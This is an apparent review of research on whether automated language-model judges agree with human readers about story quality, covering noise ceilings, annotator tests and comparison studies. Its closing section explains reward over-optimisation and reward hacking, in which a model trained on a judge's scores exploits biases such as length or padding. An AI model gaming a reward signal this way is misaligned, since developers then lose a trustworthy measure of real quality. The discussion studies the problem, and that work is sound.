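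In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), readers preferred the researchers' storytelling method 88% of the time with one model and 76% with another, and automated judges also preferred it. This is useful evidence about the method, but studies that compare only methods don't show whether judges can tell which individual stories are good, which is a harder test.

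A judge used for a leaderboard needs to agree with readers only at the system level. In training, the judge has to choose among one model's stories for one prompt, so it can't rely on differences between systems or prompts. Even an item-level correlation can overstate how well it does this if the sample includes stories from good and bad systems. The most relevant figure for training is the judge's agreement with readers on stories by one model, preferably for one prompt. Researchers can calculate this separately if enough readers have rated those stories.

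### The noise ceiling

A judge's correlation with a panel depends partly on how many readers the panel has. Suppose each story has a true score t, the average that an unlimited number of similar readers would give it. One reader's rating is t plus an error e, which is unrelated to t and to other readers' errors. If V stands for variance, the reliability of a single reader is

r = V(t) / (V(t) + V(e))

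This is also the correlation we should expect between two readers. Averaging the ratings of k readers divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

R = V(t) / (V(t) + V(e)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the Spearman-Brown formula. A perfect judge would give every story its true score. Its covariance with the readers' average would be V(t), and dividing that by the two standard deviations gives its correlation with the panel:

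noise ceiling = V(t) / √(V(t) × (V(t) + V(e)/k)) = √R

The table assumes a single-reader reliability of 0.3.

| Readers per story | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2.21 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A study from the University of Bologna had an average of 2.21 readers per story. Given the reliability of a panel that size, even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the readers' ratings. The maximum correlation is a little lower if some stories have more readers than others.

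The assumed reliability of 0.3 may be too high for fiction. Applying the formula in reverse to the ICCs for Chhun and colleagues' readers gives a single-reader reliability of about 0.11 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity. Reliability also depends on how much the stories differ in quality. If the variance in quality is halved but readers make the same errors, a reliability of 0.30 falls to 0.18. Stories from one well-trained model probably differ less than those in a mixed sample, so readers will seem to agree less about them.

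Some researchers forget to take the square root of the ICC when calculating the upper bound on a model's correlation. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), for example, describes the ICC of the average rating as the bound. With 2.21 readers, that would put the bound at 0.49, and a decent judge with a correlation of 0.60 would appear to exceed the maximum.

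### Correcting for the ceiling

Dividing an observed correlation by the noise ceiling estimates what the correlation would be with unlimited readers. With 2.21 readers per story, an observed 0.35 becomes 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. With ten readers per story, it becomes only 0.39, because the average of ten ratings contains less noise.

Researchers can estimate reliability from the ratings themselves. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, repeatedly split each image's raters into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. The correlation averaged 0.356, which the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 converts to a reliability of 0.525 for all the raters together. The square root of that reliability, a little over 0.7, is the ceiling on a model's expected correlation with the average ratings. Dividing the model's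 observed correlation of 0.262 by this ceiling gives about 0.36, which is still weak.

Underestimating reliability makes the correction too large. With 2.21 readers, an observed correlation of 0.35 is corrected to 0.50 if single-reader reliability is 0.3, but to 0.76 if it is 0.11. In a small study, the corrected figure can exceed 1. Chhun and colleagues put the ICC for coherence at 0.29, plus or minus 0.28, so their 1,056 stories were not enough to estimate it precisely.

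Shared errors also cause overcorrection. If readers tire and mark down long stories, and the judge marks them down for other reasons, some of the observed correlation comes from length. Dividing by the ceiling magnifies that part too.

The formula also treats all disagreement among readers as error. If half of the readers love horror and the other half hate it, the correction estimates how well the judge predicts the average of the two groups' ratings. A developer may care more about pleasing one group, and a high corrected correlation with the average doesn't guarantee that the judge predicts that group's ratings well.

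The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 60 stories, an observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.55. Dividing by 0.70 widens it to between 0.15 and 0.79, and any uncertainty about the ceiling would widen it further. The formula is derived for Pearson's r and is a fair approximation for Spearman's rho, but not for Kendall's tau. It is therefore best to report the uncorrected figure as well.

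### Comparing the judge with one reader

A typical reader's ratings fall well short of the noise ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of language learners' fluency by 80 people. With so many raters, the theoretical ceiling was 0.99, but a typical rater's scores correlated with the consensus at only about 0.62. A judge whose scores correlated with that consensus at 0.75 would beat the typical rater but still be well below the ceiling.

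This comparison is easy to make unfairly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), pairs of human experts had an average correlation of 0.158, while the judge had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts. But it is much easier to correlate with an average than with another individual. By the formulas above, one of those experts should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

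In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with human raters more fairly by leaving out each human in turn and scoring that person against the rest. On three sets of ratings from software engineering, the best judges from earlier studies did worse overall than the left-out humans. The researchers also warn against looking only at items that divided the raters. Those items are selected for low human agreement, so an outsider to the panel can look better than its members. When they put a left-out human in the judge's place on contested code summaries, the human seemed to have the same advantage.

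### Scores bunched at the top

A ceiling effect, which is different from the noise ceiling, occurs when most stories get scores at or near the top of the scale. If a judge gives every story 10 out of 10, its scores have no variance. Their correlation with readers' ratings is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) leaves blanks in its results where a judge gave every recording in a group the same score.

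If a judge gives 98% of stories the top score, its correlation with readers' ratings depends almost entirely on the other 2%. Similarly, if readers give nearly every story a 5, a judge that separates good stories from excellent ones will have a low correlation, and the researcher may reject it as a result. Histograms of both sets of scores take a minute to make and show either problem.

Asking the judge to spread out its scores has a limited effect. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear told two models that clustering their scores between 5 and 7 was an error, but they still didn't use the full range. Pairwise choices avoid the problem because the judge has to prefer one story, however good both are.

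### A contest for essays

That blog post also reports one of the highest agreements between a judge and readers. In it, philosophybear tested whether Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, a smaller and a larger model from Anthropic, could predict how readers had ranked entries in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The entries were review essays, not fiction. Each model scored every essay in ten head-to-head matches, five of them with the essay shown first, and philosophybear averaged the two models' rankings. Over 57 essays, the rank correlation with the readers was 0.76. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five, and the other was 19th.

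The author corrected 0.76 to about 0.80, assuming 32 raters per essay and a reliability of 0.5. If 0.5 is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a corrected value of only 0.77. A corrected value of 0.80 requires a single-rater reliability of about 0.22, which is plausible given the figures for fiction. The correction is small either way, because the average of 32 ratings is already fairly reliable.

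The result is promising but needs replication. The author decided to average the two models after seeing that each did well alone, and reran part of the experiment after finding that some files contained several essays stuck together. For many essays only a range of possible ranks was available, so the correlation is an estimate from a statistical model. The contest was over, so the models could have learned the results in training. The author thinks this is unlikely, but a test on a contest still in progress would rule it out.

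Correlations would probably be lower for fiction from a single model. The contest sample included finalists and 20 essays from outside the top 50, so quality probably varied a lot. An essay's argument may also be easier to assess than a story's effect on a reader. The judge's scores were also compared with popularity among one blog's audience. When the author asked Opus to predict the contest's results instead of judging quality, its correlation rose to 0.82, but the author suspected that its scores had become a worse guide to what the essays deserved.

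### The alternative annotator test

A researcher can't decide from a correlation of 0.5 whether to use the judge in place of a reader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three readers and usually 50 to 100 stories. The researcher leaves out one reader at a time and checks, for each story, whether the judge's score or that reader's is closer to the remaining readers' scores. Suppose three readers give a story 5, 3 and 2, and the judge gives it 3. When the first reader is left out, the others average 2.5, so the judge is closer. When the second is left out, the others average 3.5, and the judge and the reader tie, which counts in favour of both.

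The judge beats a reader if its share of wins and ties is significantly greater than the reader's share minus an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because a judge saves more money when it replaces an expert. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the readers after a correction for running several tests. Because of the allowance, it can pass while being slightly worse than the readers. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, none of them fiction. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, though some needed examples in the prompt.

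This test can reward a judge merely for giving average scores. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for ratings always gives the readers' mean for each story. But if single-reader reliability is 0.3 and ratings follow a bell curve, a judge that gives every story the average rating over all stories will be closer to two readers than a third reader is on about 58% of stories. With 100 stories, this judge should usually pass, even though its scores do not distinguish between stories.

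Ratings of news summaries showed a milder version of this. Readers gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency. The small model Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed the test for consistency, although its correlation with readers over the whole dataset was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues see capturing this kind of match as an advantage of their method, and they offer a reweighted version for lopsided ratings. The low correlation is the better guide for a judge that has to choose between stories in training.

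The test also needs each reader to rate a fair number of stories, and panels often have many readers who each rate only a few. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which had 288 people rate ten pairs each, found that the number of readers the judge beat was uninformative because there was so little data on each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by ignoring who gave which rating. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, with a statistical allowance for chance. The judge that gives every story the same score would fail, because it would lower alpha from 0.30 to about 0.15.

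Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset with their standard prompt, and the judge passed in 71 of them. No judge passed on ratings of persuasiveness, although human agreement on those ratings was 0.31. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because below about 0.1 even a judge that answers at random can pass. Their advice excludes some fiction panels, including Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers, whose agreement about writing quality was about 0.1.

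Passing either test means the judge is about as good as one more reader from the same panel, which is a low standard when a single reader's ratings correlate at only 0.55 with the true scores. The judge's mistakes are also more likely to repeat from story to story, whereas different readers make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many stories.

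## Studies in which readers and judges rate the same stories

In August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi published readers' ratings and an automated judge's scores for the same 200 short stories. Their paper, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, uses a random sample of 100 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people from outside universities, who completed 441 evaluations on a website. In each evaluation, a reader rated one story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as fluency, surprise and overall creativity. The judge, Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.3 70B, scored every story on the same qualities. Authorship was hidden from both the readers and the judge.

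The readers thought the two sets of stories were about equally good, but the judge preferred the AI stories. These are the averages for six of the qualities:

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
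| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

On average, readers rated the AI stories slightly higher on every quality except surprise, but only the differences in elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity were statistically significant. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on average on all eleven qualities, and it gave every AI story a 5 on six of them, including creativity.

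The researchers conclude that the judge has a strong bias towards AI writing. The creativity scores are poor evidence for this, because the judge's gap between AI and human stories (0.10) was no larger than the readers' (0.11). The judge already gave human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so its gap could not have been larger. The novelty scores are better evidence, because the judge's gap was 0.70 while the readers' was 0.15 (with a margin of error of about ±0.25). Fluency and flexibility show the same pattern, so the judge seems to have favoured AI stories more than the readers did.

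### Agreement about single stories

Because a judge that gives every AI story a 5 cannot help anyone choose between them, the researchers looked at the human stories, where the scores varied more, and calculated Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the readers' ratings. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, followed by 0.23 for creativity. For surprise it was 0.01, which means the judge's scores had almost no relation to the readers' ratings.

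Seven of the eleven correlations that Tutone and colleagues report were weak but statistically significant, so they overstate their results when they write in their discussion that the judge's scores "completely failed to correlate with human judgments". Having an average of only 2.21 readers per story lowered the correlations. The tau for creativity is equivalent to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35. If a single reader's reliability is 0.3, correcting for the noise ceiling raises this to about 0.50.

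Even that figure may make the judge look more accurate than it is, because its scores were bunched at the top of the scale. The human stories averaged 4.90 on creativity, so at least two-thirds of them must have received a perfect score. The correlation may only show that the judge gave lower scores to a few bad stories.

### Differences between the readers' task and the judge's

The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's instructions defined a 5 as clear, strong and unambiguous evidence of the quality being rated. A plain, competent story can be unambiguously fluent without anyone calling its prose excellent. The wording probably explains some of the gap between the judge's higher scores and the readers', though not why the gap was larger for AI stories.

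Tutone and colleagues also had the judge rate each story's usefulness, defined partly as whether it was a valid response to its prompt, and its effectiveness, defined partly as whether it satisfied the prompt. But they sent the judge only the story and the definition, not the prompt. The judge's scores for these two qualities did not correlate significantly with the readers' ratings, and a judge that had seen the prompts might have done better.

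Translation is another problem. The website offered every story in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native speakers of Italian. Each AI model translated its own stories, while Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human ones. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating Gemini's prose. Gemini may have tidied the grammar and flattened the author's voice, which would make the human stories seem more like the AI ones. If the judge was given the English originals, the translations would also weaken the correlation between its ratings and the readers'. The researchers recorded the language of each rating but reported only the readers' native languages. Analysing the English and Italian ratings separately would be an easy way to find out how much the translations mattered.

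*Steering Readerly Dynamics* has a smaller mismatch of this kind. Its rating pages showed summaries of the segments for suspense stories but the segments themselves for humorous ones.

Tutone and colleagues also argue that people and the judge mean different things by creativity. Readers' creativity ratings were most closely related to their ratings for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and did not correlate with its scores for surprise. The researchers may be right, but the comparison is unfair because a reader who loved a story could rate it higher on everything at once, while the judge scored each quality in a separate request. The researchers used separate requests because the judge's scores moved together when it gave all eleven at once.

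The choice of judge also limits the result. Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, was older than all five models whose stories it scored. The researchers chose it so that others could repeat the experiment, and they acknowledge that other judges may have different biases. They call its preference for AI stories self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the preference would have to be a bias toward AI prose in general.

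Llama 3.3 still failed as a judge of these stories. A developer who used it with this prompt to reward creativity would have had no signal, because it would have given every story the same score. But the experiment is weak evidence about judges in general, and it doesn't show how much better a newer judge with a clearer scale would have done.

### Automatic text measures

Some researchers avoid judges altogether and calculate creativity from the text. One of the oldest measures is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives each of a text's N words a probability p, based on the words before it, then

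perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

For example, two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. (In practice the calculation uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text already exists on the web. For a given length L, researchers find the share of the story's words that are not part of any run of L or more words in a large collection of web text. They then add up these shares:

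Creativity Index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

where U₅ is the share for runs of at least five words, and so on. Suppose a 20-word passage includes the seven words "it was a dark and stormy night" and nothing else that matches. For lengths 5, 6 and 7, the share of unmatched words is 13/20, or 0.65. For lengths 8 to 12, it is 1. The index is 3 × 0.65 + 5 × 1 = 6.95, out of a maximum of 8.

A writer can tell a worn-out story in entirely new sentences, which is an obvious weakness of this index. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the index's rank correlation with readers' ratings was 0.07 for creativity and no higher than 0.11 for any other quality. Allowing for the noise ceiling makes little difference to correlations this low.

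Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all of the readers' ratings, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. This may be because typos and clumsy sentences are also hard to predict, and amateur stories on Reddit contain plenty of both. Perplexity is unlikely to be a good measure of creativity, because mistakes and fresh images both raise it.

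The highest correlation for any automatic measure was 0.29, between elaboration and repetitive grammar. To measure repetition, the researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, compressed the result as one would zip a file, and divided the original size by the compressed size. They suggest the two are related because descriptive writing tends to repeat sentence structures. Length may be a simpler explanation, since longer texts usually compress better and have more room for detail.

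These measures also often disagree with one another. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared perplexity, the Creativity Index, counts of recurring grammatical patterns and an automated judge. *CLIN* (2026), a paper on judging creativity in Persian literary texts, describes substantial disagreement among such measures in its review of earlier work. It also notes that a judge's verdicts can change with the wording of its prompt.

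Still, automatic measures sometimes agree with experts. In an experiment with five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 language models, lay readers and automated judges both rated the AI stories as more creative. The experts' ratings mostly agreed with the automatic text measures, which put the human stories ahead on novelty and surprise. Whether human ratings supported the automated judges therefore depended on whether the readers were experts. Five-sentence stories also give readers very little evidence for judging a writer.

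### A creativity test for expert readers

The best-known early comparison with experts, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), used much longer stories. It adapted a psychological test of creative thinking into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about matters such as pacing, the ending, character development and originality of thought. Eight creative writing experts helped devise the test, and ten others, including writing teachers and literary agents, applied it to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots.

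Three experts assessed every story and gave a reason for each answer. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with about 9% for GPT-3.5's stories and close to 30% for those of the other two models. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests (average kappa 0.41) and much more closely on how many tests a story passed in total (correlation 0.69).

The researchers then gave the experts' task to the same three models and compared each model's answers with the experts' majority verdict. The average kappas were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. GPT-4 did best on originality of thought, at 0.31, but its answers on most other tests were no better than chance.

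These figures are surprisingly low. The models missed a difference between the *New Yorker* stories and the AI stories that the experts found obvious. Based on the published pass rates, a crude rule that passed every *New Yorker* story on every test and failed every AI story would have had a kappa of about 0.5.

However, the gap between human and AI stories may be wider in this sample than in most. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which reanalysed several such datasets, points out that the human stories were all highly literary, with none by casual or mid-level writers. This probably also made it easier for the experts to agree on the total scores.

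All three judges are now obsolete, so the result is mostly of historical interest. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, repeated the test with ten models, including some newer ones. They checked whether each model ranked the three AI stories for a plot in the same order as the experts. With the original prompts, the average rank correlations were between −0.40 and 0.25. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and the much older Claude 1.3 each ordered 64% of pairs correctly.

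Li and colleagues improved the judge's results by giving it the *New Yorker* story for comparison. For each of the 14 tests, the judge rated how much better or worse the AI story was than the published one, once with the stories in each order. An AI story passed if, on average, it was rated no more than slightly worse. Claude 3.5's accuracy rose to 75%, and its rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.14 to 0.49.

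A good story to compare against may well help a judge, but this experiment was small. Twelve plots with three AI stories each make only 36 pairs, so the rise from 64% to 75% is a difference of four pairs. The researchers also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts' rankings, which makes the method look better than it would on new stories. The results also depended heavily on the rating scale. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the correlation was 0.22 on a five-point scale, 0.01 on a seven-point scale and −0.07 on a three-point scale, so the five-point result may be due to chance.

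Li and colleagues report good results on a second set of stories, which is reassuring. But the method needs a strong human story, or at least a strong AI one, for every prompt, so it would be awkward to use in training, where a model may respond to thousands of prompts that nobody has answered well.

### Longer fiction in English and Chinese

Most of these stories take a few minutes to read. In *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 500 longer ones, half in English and half in Chinese. The English stories averaged about 6,300 words. Each language had 50 prize-winning stories, 50 human stories from the web, 50 by GPT-4o, 50 by a smaller Chinese model built for long texts, and 50 that GPT-4o wrote from outlines of the human stories. Eight experienced readers of literature from a university arts faculty rated the stories, with two readers for each story.

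These readers clearly preferred human writing, unlike the volunteers who read much shorter stories for Tutone and colleagues. They gave the English prize-winners 4.60 out of 5 for overall quality, the web stories 4.08 and GPT-4o's stories 2.91. The gap was wider in Chinese, where GPT-4o averaged 2.24. The readers probably didn't prefer human writing only because they recognized the AI stories, since they correctly identified just 56% of GPT-4o's English stories as AI-written.

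Length may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues had the readers highlight passages that were especially well or badly written. In the AI stories, the good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, and later chapters often repeated earlier ones. Tutone and colleagues asked their models for only 200 to 500 words, which leaves little room for these problems to develop. GPT-4o is much weaker than current models, so this pattern may be less pronounced now.

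Wang and colleagues tested ten judges. They calculated correlations separately for human stories, AI stories and stories from outlines, then averaged the three, so a judge could not score well just by telling human stories from AI ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of overall quality, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.47 in English and 0.48 in Chinese. Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the judge that Tutone and colleagues used, averaged 0.24 and 0.27. This gap is a good reason not to generalise from a single Llama model.

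Even 0.48 leaves much room for improvement. The readers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.74 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, which would put the noise ceiling at around 0.92 for two readers per story. The ceiling within each kind of story is probably lower, because readers easily agree that a prize-winner is better than a repetitive AI story, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.48.

The prompt made almost as much difference as the choice of judge. Under the original instructions, judges had to look for listed faults and merits before scoring plot, character and setting. Removing this list and asking only for an explanation and a score raised Claude's average correlation from 0.31 to 0.45 in both languages. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also improved.

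The researchers also tried a longer list, adding the faults and merits that readers had most often written in, which they did especially often for AI stories. With the longer list, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.49 on English AI stories but fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on human stories. Some of the gain may not carry over to new stories, because the added items came from the same dataset. A rubric made from the typical flaws of AI writing can be a worse guide to human writing, so a judge that passes a check on one kind of story needs another check before it is used on the other.

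GPT-4o rated all the AI-written stories higher than the readers did, with the largest gap for its own. The gap was smaller for stories it had written from human outlines.

### Results with newer judges

Automated judges from 2025 and 2026 have done better in some studies, particularly on concrete questions. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators 200 very short stories in which a person or a small model had rewritten the ending to fit a changed event. Without knowing which endings were human-written, the annotators rated whether each story was logical, causally connected and complete. They also marked the stages of the plot, from which the researchers calculated how much narrative structure each story had.

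Annotators disagreed even on these questions. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and then looks for something else he can afford. One annotator gave this the lowest mark for logic, because a person with no money can't afford anything. Another gave it the highest, reasoning that Evan might have forgotten only the large sum he needed for the bicycle.

Gemini 3 Flash had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators. A typical annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40, which by the Spearman-Brown formula would rise to about 0.44 with three others. Gemini therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as another annotator would have, though a perfect judge could have reached about 0.77.

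The result also concerns a narrow task. Liu, Muston and colleagues chose to measure whether a text works as a story at all, rather than whether it is a good one, because they think people disagree too much about quality. Gemini's success on missing plot stages is therefore little reason to trust its judgments of voice or originality.

The researchers picked Gemini from three candidates because it agreed most closely with the same ratings. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) similarly compared a range of models against three graduate students' ratings of 80 stories before choosing Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a sensible way to choose a judge, but it tends to slightly inflate the chosen model's measured agreement, so testing it on a second set of ratings would give a fairer estimate.

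The highest agreement is in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The judge did slightly worse than a human annotator on questions about quality and slightly better on questions about diversity, such as labelling genre, tone and style. According to the paper, the comparison favours the judge because it was measured against the annotators' combined verdict. The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement.

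Interactive stories are a harder case because the reader takes part. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) compared people's ratings with automated judges' scores. Both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and Claude Opus 4.6 near the top. In the middle of the ranking, people rated Doubao, Gemini and Qwen much higher than the judges did, and GLM-5 lower. The largest disagreements were about the user's experience. The judges were better at telling whether a transcript made sense as a story than whether a person had wanted to continue it. A developer could reasonably use such judges to find the best models in a large field, but not to decide between two mid-ranked ones.

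The evidence is mixed on whether automated judges do worst on emotion. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites work on the psychological depth of stories in which judges' correlations with human ratings averaged 0.51 and were highest for empathy, at 0.68. The empathy figure is far above anything Llama 3.3 achieved on surprise.

The survey's evidence on specialised judges is also mixed. NovelCritique, a small model trained on readers' reviews of whole books, matched human ratings better than GPT-4o did. In another experiment, training a model on human ratings worked no better than prompting it. Having the judge first map out the causes and effects in a plot improved its correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6%. These are relative gains, so a correlation of 0.30 would become at most 0.35.

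Newer models may still prefer AI prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compare sections of published scientific papers with versions written by the same two models. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The texts were not fiction, and the researchers assumed that the published sections were better instead of asking readers. They reversed the preference by adjusting the judge's rubrics using examples of expert writing. But rubrics adjusted until human text wins may only reward signs of human authorship, so a panel of readers would have to confirm that the judge had become better at recognising good writing.

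The main comparisons are below. The figures in the last column are different statistics and cannot be ranked against one another.

| Study | Stories | Panel | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues | 100 human, 100 AI | 115 volunteers, 2.21 ratings per story | Llama 3.3 70B | Judge favoured AI stories and readers barely did; tau of at most 0.31 on human stories |
| Five-sentence story experiment | By 60 people and 60 models | Lay readers and experts | Language models | Judges and lay readers favoured AI stories; experts mostly sided with text measures |
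| Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues | 12 from *The New Yorker*, 36 AI | 10 experts, three per story | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Average kappas from −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | The same 36 AI stories | The same experts' ratings | Claude 3.5, with a published story for comparison | 75% of pairs in the experts' order |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 long stories, English and Chinese | Eight arts-faculty readers, two per story | Ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet best | r of 0.47 (English) and 0.48 (Chinese) for overall quality |
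| Liu, Muston and colleagues | 200 very short retellings | Three annotators | Gemini 3 Flash | Average rho of 0.44, about the same as one more annotator |
| *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* | Short AI stories | Human annotators | Language model | 89.9% agreement, against 91.6% between people |
| *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* | Interactive AI stories | Human participants | Language models | Agreement on the top models, less on the middle ones |

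## Models trained on a judge's scores and then read by people

A judge that agrees fairly well with readers can become a poor guide once a developer trains a model on its scores. Suppose a judge gives higher scores for good endings but also for descriptions of weather. Among ordinary stories, the weather adds only a point or two, so the judge still ranks them reasonably well. But weather is much easier to add than a good ending, so after a hundred rounds of training, every story may be full of it. The scores will have risen, but they will no longer be good evidence that the stories have improved.

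This is over-optimisation. Training changes the stories the judge scores, so any agreement between the judge and readers measured before training may no longer hold.

### Noise and bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies unpredictably from story to story. Bias comes from features that the judge consistently over-rewards, such as length.

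Noise alone makes training inefficient but not harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the score is quality plus unrelated noise and both follow a bell curve. The expected quality of a story with score s is then

average quality + (s − average score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

The fraction has the same form as the reliability of a single reader. If it is 0.3, a story that scores 10 points above average should be 3 points better than average. Because the fraction is always positive, stories with higher scores would still be better on average. If quality falls while the score rises, this kind of noise can't explain it, and the cause is probably a bias that the model has learned to exploit.

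### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how quality changes as training continues. Their experiments are now old and were not about fiction. They used models from the GPT-3 family that followed general instructions. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model on scores from one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

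They measured how far training had moved the model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one takes texts that the trained model writes and compares the probability that it gives each text with the probability that the starting model gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio. It is zero if training has changed nothing. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score gained since the start of training is approximately

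R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At e (about 2.7) times that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. This is an example with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| d | Divergence (d²) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
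| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The training score keeps climbing throughout. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a human panel would need a great many readings to tell d = 2 from d = 4. A model well past its peak can still beat the model it started from, as at d = 6, so a win over the starting model does not rule out over-optimisation.

Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

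They also fitted a curve, d(a − bd), for a simpler method in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the best. They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it does more than fit the data used to choose it.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) took the amount of preference data into account and found that performance grows roughly as

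√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence that training may use. Once K exceeds log M, further training adds nothing. More data helps very slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 41%. Neither paper used people as the gold standard. The first used GPT-4's choices, and the second used a large reward model.

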